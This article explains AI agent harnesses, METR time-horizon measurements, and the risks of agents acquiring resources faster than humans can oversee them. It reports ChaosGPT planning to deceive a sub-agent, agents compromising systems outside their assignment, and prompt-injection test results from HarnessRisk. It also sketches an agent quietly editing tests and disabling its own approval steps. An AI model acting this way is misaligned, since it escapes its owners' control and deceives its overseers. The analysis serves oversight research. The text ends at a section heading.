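# AI agent frameworks for long projects: resource acquisition and the speed of human oversight

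## What agent frameworks are and why they raise concern

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. An agent framework is a reusable package for building that software. Since late 2022, developers have used frameworks to connect language models to search engines, files, databases and other programs. The agents they build now write code, handle customers' queries and do research, in some cases for hours at a time. Many people who study AI risk worry that software that can spend money, run programs and start further agents might do so in ways that nobody approved, and before anyone notices.

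### A small website, step by step

Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an agent to build a one-page website with opening hours and an order form, and to put it online. The agent's language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own it can write the code for the page, but it cannot save the file, open a browser to check that the form works, or rent space on a server. It also retains nothing from one call to the next. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, hold that a language model by itself is not an agent because it lacks at least lasting memory and tools that reach the outside world.

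The harness, which is all the software around the model that runs its loop, tools, memory and permissions, supplies both. In the bakery's case, the harness sends the model the owner's request and a list of available tools. The model's reply contains a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the text to write and the file to write it to. The harness carries out the call, saves the file and sends the result back to the model, which then produces the next call. Later calls might open the page in a browser, fix a dead button, register a web address and upload the files. A run is one continuous attempt of this kind, from the initial instruction until the agent stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting and observing, and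 counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop.

Two parts of the harness limit what the agent can do. The sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate the agent from other systems. The bakery's sandbox might contain only the project folder and a connection to the hosting company. Permission rules determine which actions inside the sandbox run automatically and which need the owner's approval. Registering a web address costs money, so a cautiously configured harness would require approval first.

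Gertler and colleagues distinguish the sandbox from permissions because each can fail while the other holds. If the permission rules are too loose, an agent could delete the bakery's only copies of its photographs without ever leaving its sandbox. Approval rules, in turn, cannot contain a process that has escaped its sandbox. Credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems, complicate both. If the owner leaves the hosting company's master key in the project folder, the agent can reach whatever that key opens, however tight the sandbox looks.

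A programmer could write all of this by hand. A framework offers the common parts ready-made: the loop, the connections to various models, the format for describing tools. People call frameworks middleware because the software they produce sits in the middle, between the model and the systems it acts on, much as older middleware sits between a business application and its databases. (LangChain, the best-known framework, also uses "middleware" for something narrower, an add-on that lets a developer adjust what the model receives at a given point in the loop.)

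Writers have not settled on a vocabulary, which matters when comparing accounts of what an agent did and which part of it failed. Some reserve "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the model runs, such as the standing instructions and the tool list, and "harness" for the software that runs the model. Reid and colleagues distinguish the two by function. Their harness runs the loop and may hold the approval checkpoints, while their scaffold provides tools and memory. In *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, LangChain's founder, Chase (2025), defines a framework as a set of building blocks, a runtime as what keeps an agent going in production, and a harness as a system with prompts, planning tools and file access already installed. He concedes that the lines are blurry and that one of his own products is both a runtime and a framework. Gertler and colleagues have the simplest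 usage, and it loses little. They call the whole layer a "harness" because harnesses keep rebuilding the scaffold's contents during a run.

### From LangChain to Claude Code

Harrison Chase released LangChain on 24 October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. Chase (2024) recalls in *LangChain's Second Birthday* that its tagline was about connecting language models to outside sources of computation and data. According to Chase (2025) in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, it began as a side project of perhaps 800 lines of code and packaged patterns he had seen among people experimenting with language models. He and a co-founder started a company around it in February 2023. By that summer developers were complaining, because LangChain hid some of the prompts it sent to the model, and the shortcuts that made it quick to start with also made it harder to customise an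 agent for real use. In early 2024 the company responded by releasing LangGraph, which gave developers control over every prompt.

LangChain was a kit for programmers. In the spring of 2023, two projects offered something closer to a finished agent, which took a goal in plain English and kept working toward it. Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could run a company by itself. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that a friend's joke gave the prototype its name, BabyAGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and that Nakajima then concluded it would work better as an agent for tasks than as an autonomous founder. According to a readme on GitHub, the code-sharing site, the original agent dates to 28 March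 2023, and the pared-down version has 140 lines, 105 of them code. Nakajima's first version did not execute its own answers, but other developers soon built versions that acted on the internet.

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small software company, uploaded Auto-GPT (later written AutoGPT) two days after that date, on 30 March. By 21 April it had more than 100,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. Weng (2023) reproduced the standing instructions that AutoGPT sent to the model, which show how little machinery an agent needs. They listed twenty commands, including searching Google, browsing a website, writing and deleting files, running a Python program, sending a tweet and, from the beginning, starting, messaging and deleting other agents. The instructions told the model to choose only from that list, to decide "without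 seeking user assistance", and to save anything important to a file at once, because its short-term memory held only about 4,000 words. Each reply had to follow a fixed format with a field for the chosen command, which AutoGPT then read and carried out.

AutoGPT also had a "continuous mode" that let it act without the user's approval. The Quint quotes the accompanying warning that the agent could "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". In a video of 5 April 2023, a user switched the mode on and gave an agent named ChaosGPT five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* describes what followed. ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device. It then started a second agent, running on the weaker GPT-3.5, to do further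 research. When that agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive it into ignoring its programming. The plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. Its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

The stunt provides almost no evidence about whether agents acquire things on their own initiative, since a person wrote the goals. It did show that anyone could give an agent any goal and turn off the approvals, and that in 2023 the main protection against harm was that the agents were incompetent.

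Measurements also show this incompetence. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that are simple in concept but take several steps of browsing, reading files and calculating. People answered 92% correctly, while GPT-4 answered 15% correctly when a human picked its tools. AutoGPT, which let GPT-4 pick its own tools, was slow, and the GAIA team, which included a member from AutoGPT, called its results disappointing. *Eliza* (2025), a paper on a later agent framework, lists AutoGPT's scores as about 15% on the easiest questions, under 1% on the middle level and zero on the hardest, for an average of 5%. GPT-4 with no tools averaged 4%.

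Weng gave three reasons why agents of that generation stalled. The model could take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so it lost access to earlier history and instructions. It planned poorly over long stretches and rarely adjusted to unexpected errors. And since the model and its tools communicated in ordinary language, a reply in the wrong format could break the loop, and much of the code in these projects therefore only parsed the model's output. Cost was also a problem, because every pass through the loop required another paid call to OpenAI, even when the agent was making no progress. The current page for *BabyAGI* on PyPI, the Python package index, says that its author has archived the 2023 version and describes the successor as "Not meant for production use".

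Some of the failure was certainly due to the harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a result on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research: GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, solved 6.7% of the hard tasks under AutoGPT and 21.5% under a harness built for the benchmark. But most of the improvement since then seems to have come from better models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 165 of the GAIA questions, and the best result was 64.8%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in a general-purpose harness. These may not be the same questions on which AutoGPT averaged 5%, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the choice of questions is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The choice of harness made almost no difference to the older GPT-4.1, which scored 50.3% on the same test in one harness and 49.7% in another.

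Reid and colleagues attribute the rapid gains since late 2024 largely to training inside the AI companies. One method rewards a model when a program confirms that its work is right, for example when code passes its tests. Over many attempts, the model gets better at planning and using tools. This helps explain why the companies that make the models now also make the harnesses. Anthropic has Claude Code and OpenAI has Codex, both built first for programming, where such checks are plentiful. Gertler and colleagues note that developers train models together with particular harnesses, which blurs the boundary between the two and presumably gives a company that owns both an advantage over makers of outside frameworks. They also describe an OpenAI team that used agents to build a product with about a million lines of code, none written by hand. The product is still in internal use and early outside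 testing.

Independent frameworks are still in use. Chase claimed in October 2025 that LangChain had 80 million monthly downloads. But his company, like the model developers, has also built a harness, which he describes as a general-purpose version of Claude Code.

### The concern as three claims

People have worried about controlling AI agents since AutoGPT's release. In April 2023, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that he could easily imagine such agents being difficult to control, though he thought large accidental bills were the most immediate risk. The concern became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The statement that "agents could get out of control" is too vague to check because it contains at least three claims: that agents will carry out long projects, that some of them will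 acquire resources beyond their task, and that they will do so faster than people can respond. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, one agent might work on a company's accounts for a month without accessing anything it shouldn't, while another might pick up a stray password in its first five minutes.

An agent can complete a long project only if its errors are very rare or can be repaired. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the project, it will finish a hundred-step project only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. An agent that can fix its mistakes can tolerate a higher error rate, but it needs a way to detect them. Researchers track progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an agent completes at a stated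 success rate. Agents would also need to handle long projects outside programming. Reid and colleagues call software the exception because tests expose errors quickly, whereas in law a qualified person has to judge the work. Someone must also be willing to pay for a long run and let the agent work without intervening.

Resource acquisition means that an agent gains money, computing power, credentials or the help of other agents, with or without permission. An agent building a bakery's website acquires a resource when it buys a web address with the card the owner supplied, and nobody objects. It would be worrying if the same agent found the key to another customer's server and used it because the site was loading slowly. That can happen only if something valuable is within reach, the model outputs the call to take it, and the harness lets the call through. The model does not have to desire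 power for any of this to happen. Investigators need a record of what the owner authorised and a log of what the agent took.

The word "some" makes this claim easy to satisfy, so it also matters how often the behavior occurs and which harness it was measured in. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI found in preliminary tests that its models' tendency to compromise systems outside their assignment could be more than a hundred times lower under a released product's harness and instructions than in a research set-up. The figure comes from a single evaluation by the developer itself, but if it is even roughly right, a rate is hard to interpret without a description of the harness.

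The claim about speed compares two intervals. The first runs from an agent's unauthorized action to the point where undoing it becomes hard, for example because the agent has copied a credential elsewhere or used it to open more accounts. The second runs from the same action to containment, which means stopping the agent and removing the access it gained. This second interval includes the detection delay, the time before a responsible person learns of the action. The claim is true wherever the first interval is shorter than the second. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene, and that the volume of alerts can overwhelm procedures designed for human-paced work. Monitoring and automatic controls also matter, since even a slow agent stays ahead of its overseers if nobody checks on it for three weeks, and speed doesn't help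 an agent if the harness blocks the call automatically.

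## How a harness turns single model calls into a long project

An agent that works for six hours is a series of separate model calls. The harness connects them by keeping a written history of the run and sending it to the model with each call. This method goes back to *ReAct*, a 2022 paper by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, in which a language model repeatedly wrote a thought, named an action (such as a Wikipedia search) and received the result. Gertler and colleagues credit the paper with formalizing this cycle, and most harnesses still run some version of it.

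### The loop

```
history = [standing instructions, tool list, user's request]

repeat up to max_steps times:
    reply = model(history)              # one model call
    add reply to history

    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply                    # the run ends here

    for each tool call in reply:
        if permission rules allow it:
            result = execute(call)
        else:
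            result = "not permitted"
        add result to history

stop                                    # step limit
```

In the bakery's case, the harness first adds a line to the history confirming that it saved the page, and later adds the browser's error message about the broken order button. The model is the same in every call, but its output changes because the text it receives has changed.

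The permission check in the middle lets a harness block a purchase or pause to ask the owner. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that supervising every step can turn automation into a stream of approval prompts, so developers usually exempt routine calls.

The history grows with every call. If each call adds 500 words, the hundredth sends about 50,000 words, and the model will have processed about 2.5 million in total. AI companies often discount text that repeats from one call to the next, but that text still counts toward the limit on how much a model can take in at once. A long project will eventually reach that limit.

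### What long work adds

The usual remedy, which developers call compaction, is to have the model summarize the history when it nears the limit and then continue from the summary. Anything the summary omits is missing from every later call. If the bakery's owner wrote in the first message that the old website must stay up until Monday, and the summary leaves that out, the agent may take the old site down on Saturday even though no part of the harness malfunctioned.

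Harnesses also keep important information in files, so that the agent can read them and continue after its conversation is summarized or it crashes. Gertler and colleagues describe production systems that keep a progress log for each project and store the plan outside the chat window. The plan can be as simple as a list of tasks with a status next to each. Stale files cause trouble, since an old note that the hosting bill is unpaid will influence the model just as much after the owner has paid it.

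Another way to save space is to start a sub-agent, which is a second agent with its own empty history and a narrower assignment. The bakery's agent might start one to compare hosting companies. The sub-agent reads thirty web pages and returns a paragraph, and only that paragraph enters the main agent's history. Several sub-agents can also work at once. However, the main agent can't see how a sub-agent reached its answer, and a person reconstructing the run has to read several histories instead of one. Sub-agents also cost money. In one comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, a single agent spent 20 minutes and $9 building a computer game that didn't work, while a fuller harness with several agents took six hours and $200 to build one that did, using the same model and prompt. Because the second run cost more than twenty times as much, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement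 came from the design and how much from the extra spending.

Much of the rest of the harness is ordinary engineering. If a web server fails to respond, the harness waits and tries again. If a command hangs, a timeout ends it. Checkpoints save the state of the work, so a crash in the fifth hour doesn't erase the first four hours of progress. A scheduler can also start the harness every hour, or whenever an email arrives, and each new run begins by reading the notes that the last one left. A project can go on for weeks this way even if no single run lasts longer than ten minutes. To end the project, someone has to find and delete the schedule as well as kill the current run.

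Tests let an agent find its own mistakes. For the bakery, a test could be a small program that fills in the order form and checks that an email arrives. Gertler and colleagues distinguish between telling the model to run tests, which influences its output but guarantees nothing, and building the check into the harness so that it runs regardless of the model's reply. A built-in check can still be too lenient, for example if it confirms that an email arrived but not that the order in it is correct.

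Agents on long projects need many tools, and developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of a harness and a service. Ten harnesses and fifty services required 500 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, reduces that to sixty, one for each harness and one for each service. Each service offers an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools, describes them in plain language and specifies their inputs. Any harness that supports the protocol can then use those tools, whether the service is a calendar, a database or a payment system.

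Gertler and colleagues call MCP an emerging standard, but they also list ways it increases exposure to attack. Tool descriptions go into the model's prompt, so whoever writes a description can influence the agent. A tool can also change after someone has vetted it and still be trusted. In one reported vulnerability, the code editor Cursor had access to a company's database through MCP, and text from the company's outside users passed through the same workflow as trusted commands. The agent could act on that text with its full authority.

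### How errors add up

The 37% chance of finishing a hundred steps at 99% reliability assumes that the agent repairs no errors. If checks catch and repair nine errors in ten, lasting errors fall from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand, and the chance rises to about 90%. With the same checks, the agent has about a 37% chance of finishing a thousand steps, so repairing 90% of errors allows a project about ten times as long at the same odds.

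The timing of the checks also matters. If a perfect test runs only at the end and the agent starts over after each failure, the agent will need 2.7 attempts on average, or about 270 steps. If the test instead runs after every ten steps and the harness can return to the last good checkpoint, the average is about 111 steps. Programming suits agents so well in large part because a program can be tested piece by piece with almost no effort.

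These calculations assume that errors are independent, like rolls of a die, but often they aren't. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports results for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. Retrying could help only on the remaining third, where the outcome varied. Checks can also share the agent's errors. If the agent has misread the owner's request, the tests it writes will probably contain the same misreading, and the website will pass them. The nine-in-ten estimate may be too low for crashed programs, but it is likely far too high for misread instructions.

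### Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

Counting steps is awkward, because nobody agrees on what a step is. METR's time horizon avoids the problem by using human working time as the unit. Its suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, from about a second to more than 20 hours long. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them against the clock and averages the successful times, or asks an expert for an estimate where it has no such time. Agents then attempt each task several times. In a March post on its statistics, METR (2026) explains how it fits a curve for each agent, relating the chance of success to the length of the task, *t*. The formula is equivalent to:

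P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The 50% horizon is *h*, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it is far below the 50% horizon when β is small.

The first four values in the table come from the version of the suite that METR (2026) released in January. METR has since corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

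| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours |

In the January release, horizons doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these numbers. On the older suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

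METR warns that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a task from the far end of the suite might occupy an agent for only a few hours. It also cautions that the human times come from people who are new to the task, like freelancers on their first day, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. The uncertainty is also large. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under 3 hours to about 12, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

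### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

In the simplest model of long work, the agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of a task. If this failure rate is λ, the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−λt). Success falls to 80% at t = 0.223/λ and to 50% at t = 0.693/λ, so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit a constant failure rate. Its 50% time horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would then predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

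Some of this gap comes from the curve-fitting. The mistake that METR later corrected made every curve too shallow, which pushed 80% horizons down and strong models' 50% horizons up. The formula is also very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR altered the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Errors in the task lengths also widen the gap. After a rough adjustment for those errors, METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 were 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was then one sixth of the 50% horizon, still about half of what a constant failure rate would give.

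The rest of the gap is probably real, and GPT-5's results suggest why. If an agent reliably completes some long tasks and reliably fails other, shorter ones, its overall success rate will fall slowly as tasks lengthen, whatever formula METR uses to fit the curve. Task length then only loosely predicts whether the agent will fail. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five should plan on tasks perhaps a tenth to a sixth as long as its 50% horizon.

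For work such as moving money, an 80% success rate would still be far too low. If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, but this would be hard to verify. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, more than its entire suite contains. If even 2% of tasks were unfair, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

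### How far to trust the trend

Outside researchers have reanalyzed METR's data and found that the growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's adjustment for noisy task lengths lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a roughly similar proportion. Because reasonable corrections can either raise or lower the horizons, it seems unwise to rely on any one model's estimate.

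*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian estimated how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If he is right, some of the early doublings took little improvement in the models, and the later ones are more impressive than they look on METR's chart.

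On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

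OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on OpenAI's own work. METR had already estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for a competitor's older model on METR's task suite. OpenAI's agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that serve models (25%).

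In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam concludes from company data like these that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work, and that the gap between the two is growing. His evidence for the gap is strong, although METR's warnings that its tasks are clean and self-contained give reason to expect one. His criticism applies mainly to forecasters who extend the chart to projects lasting months or years. METR's January note makes a similar point about projects of that length, since most of those done by humans involve working with other people and no task in METR's suite does. In the OpenAI figures, success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so they are not a sign of stagnation.

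### The same model in a different harness

All of these measurements test a model inside a particular harness, and changing the harness can change the result a lot. For example, GPT-4o scored about three times as high on the hard CORE-Bench tasks in a harness built for that benchmark as it did in AutoGPT.

Gertler and colleagues collect other examples. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on a mobile-programming test with the open-source harness OpenCode and 12% with Cursor. The test had only 50 tasks, so the model solved one with OpenCode and six with Cursor. On a different set of programming problems, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with an optimized one. In the most carefully controlled comparison, researchers kept the model and tasks the same and applied a single package of harness changes. The number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. The researchers had chosen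 conditions in which the model could take in relatively little text at once.

METR's data provide a counterexample. When it moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran three models on the new suite under both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 56 minutes under the old software and 57 under the new, and the horizon for OpenAI's o3 was 116 minutes under the old and 119 under the new. METR did find small but statistically significant differences in task scores for o3 and GPT-4o on the older suite. Perhaps the choice of harness matters little when both are competent and the task fits comfortably in the history, but matters a great deal when the history overflows. That would fit the controlled comparison, though nobody designed these experiments to test it. If so, harness effects should be largest on long projects, which are also the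 hardest to measure.

### Which parts of a harness fail under attack

The harness also affects how easily an outsider can turn an agent against its owner. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open-source harnesses: OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot. The study tried six models on OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents that people can run on their own machines, and four on each of the others.

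Each of the 128 test cases gives the agent a legitimate job in three successive messages from its owner and hides a malicious instruction in the material the agent has to handle. In one case, the owner asks the agent to set up a document search and summarize three policy topics. The settings file that comes with the job calls for a secret token in plain text and access to the whole workspace. A safe agent writes the summary but keeps the token hidden and the access narrow. All services, payments and credentials in the tests are fake. Bai and colleagues ran every case three times with each combination of model and harness and had GPT-5.4 judge the records. Its verdicts on attacks agreed with automatic checks about 90% of the time.

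The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded for the four models tested on all three harnesses. The bottom row is a simple average of the four.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| Average | 55.2% | 42.4% | 33.0% |

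Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 75.6% of the time and against Claude Opus 4.7 47.7% of the time, though the study tested both models only on OpenClaw. GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. These results don't establish that OpenClaw has the worst design, because Bai and colleagues ran it at its lowest setting for how much the model reasons before acting and left the other controls at their defaults. The harnesses also differ in their instructions and tools, so the study compares each harness as a whole.

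The agents usually completed the owner's job whether or not the attack succeeded. On OpenClaw, 59% of runs were both useful to the owner and unsafe, compared with 43% on Hermes and 38% on Nanobot. An owner who checks only whether the work got done would notice nothing wrong in those runs.

Configuration, where someone sets up credentials, connections and permission rules, was the weakest function on all three harnesses. Bai and colleagues suggest that attacks work well here because the owner has asked for the settings to change, and the attacker needs to alter only one of them, such as an approval step that can be switched off. OpenClaw also did badly when installing extensions and when taking consequential actions such as payments, where an attacker can swap the recipient in an otherwise legitimate request. Memory was a weak point on Nanobot. An agent would at first distrust a document,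 then store its contents after a later message from the owner described it as approved.

Agents often failed to stop attacks they had spotted. MiniMax M3 on OpenClaw flagged a concrete risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2%. When the task was to recover from a break-in, agents often identified the contaminated material but left the unsafe token or extension in place. This is a bad sign for plans that rely on agents to clean up after other agents.

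HarnessRisk tests deception by outsiders in short workflows, with a limit of 30 minutes for each call to the harness. It doesn't measure how often an agent would loosen its own controls on a long project with no attacker involved. Gertler and colleagues describe how that could happen, now that coding agents write parts of their own harnesses. An agent might first edit a test to accept incomplete work, then give a new tool permission to change files, and later disable the approval step for that tool. Each edit could look like routine maintenance. Someone would have to compare the harness at the end of the run with the one the owner approved at the start to notice the pattern.

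## Why companies give agents more autonomy and less review

A harness can require a person to approve every tool call, but then someone has to watch the agent, and the customer usually wanted to save that person's time. For this reason, Shi and DiFranzo describe reduced supervision as part of the product. How much supervision remains depends on who profits from longer unattended runs and who bears the consequences when one goes wrong.

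### Who earns more when agents run longer

Model developers profit most directly, because they charge by use. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay per token (a few characters of text), according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Because the harness resends the history with every call, a run with twice as many calls uses about four times as many tokens. Summaries and discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, but an agent that works all afternoon still brings in far more revenue than a chatbot that answers ten questions. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes the company's growth to customers deploying more agents, which complete more steps and use more tokens per task.

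Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to documents it filed before going public in November. US rules require audits of the annual figures in such filings but not the part-year figures, so the 2026 figure is probably unaudited. Usage-based revenue accounted for $24.2 billion of the increase over the same months of 2025 and subscriptions for $6.5 billion, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Both categories include long runs and short questions, so neither shows how much revenue comes from unattended work. The evidence for OpenAI's revenue is much weaker. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was near $70 billion.

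Makers of open-source frameworks earn nothing from downloads, so they depend on developers choosing to build on their framework over others. Soon after AutoGPT appeared, Chen argued in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, written for the venture capital firm Sequoia, that developers flock to the project with the most complete set of plugins. Each plugin also lets an agent do more without a person. Model developers now compete for this business too. According to the investor research site Sacra, Anthropic is beta testing Claude Managed Agents, a service that supplies the agent loop and a place to run it for longer tasks. A company that sells both the model and the harness earns more the longer the agent works, and it also sets the defaults for when the agent stops to ask.

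The customers hope to save labor. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey conducted in May and June. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling up agents in at least one business function, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. Nearly a third of all respondents said their company had decided against buying a piece of software because coding agents could build it in-house.

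### What the productivity studies found

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence from inside one company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code. The paper follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed, a method called staggered difference-in-differences.

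Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Some of that rise was company-wide and could have had other causes, so the study's main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Output rose only about 12% when developers first adopted the tools, and the rest of the gain came with months of use. The size of the effect is uncertain. Two alternative methods found smaller gains from adoption that were not statistically significant, though He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute growth caused by AI to the passage of time. The company was also close to a best case, because it had unlimited spending on tokens and a lot of new code. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant.

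Spending on Claude Code grew much faster than output, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That works out to roughly $19 per pull request, still little next to a developer's salary. Over the study period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, so managers who watched that number would have seen no reason to bring human review back. He et al. caution that reversals miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

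*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether writing more code leads to more software. It combines public GitHub activity with usage records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the AI coding tools, on more than 100,000 developers. The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. Developers with all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

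Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by treating AI output and human effort as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is worthless without a matching amount of human effort.) A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows how strong a limit this is. If *A* is the amount of code, *H* the human effort that turns it into releases, and *Y* the output, then

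Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A*, *H* and *Y* all start at 1, raising *A* to 2.8, which matches the 180% increase, raises output by only 24%. An infinite amount of code would raise it by 26%. If agents also took over the human stages and raised *H* to 2.8, output would rise by 180%.

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their company's operating earnings, about the same share as in 2025. The 37% is the share of respondents who reported any gain, so it would not rise if companies that had already benefited gained more. It is also based on what employees believe and covers all uses of AI, not just agents.

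A manager who sees a lot more code but little more profit can either spend less on AI or automate the stages where people still hold things up. The company studied by He and colleagues largely automated review. The studies make this tempting because they suggest that the remaining human steps become more valuable as code gets cheaper, but they don't show that automating those steps would increase profit. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps went unused because they were bad or because users hadn't found them. Cutting review would make quality worse and wouldn't help users find the apps.

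### When review pays the company that runs the agent

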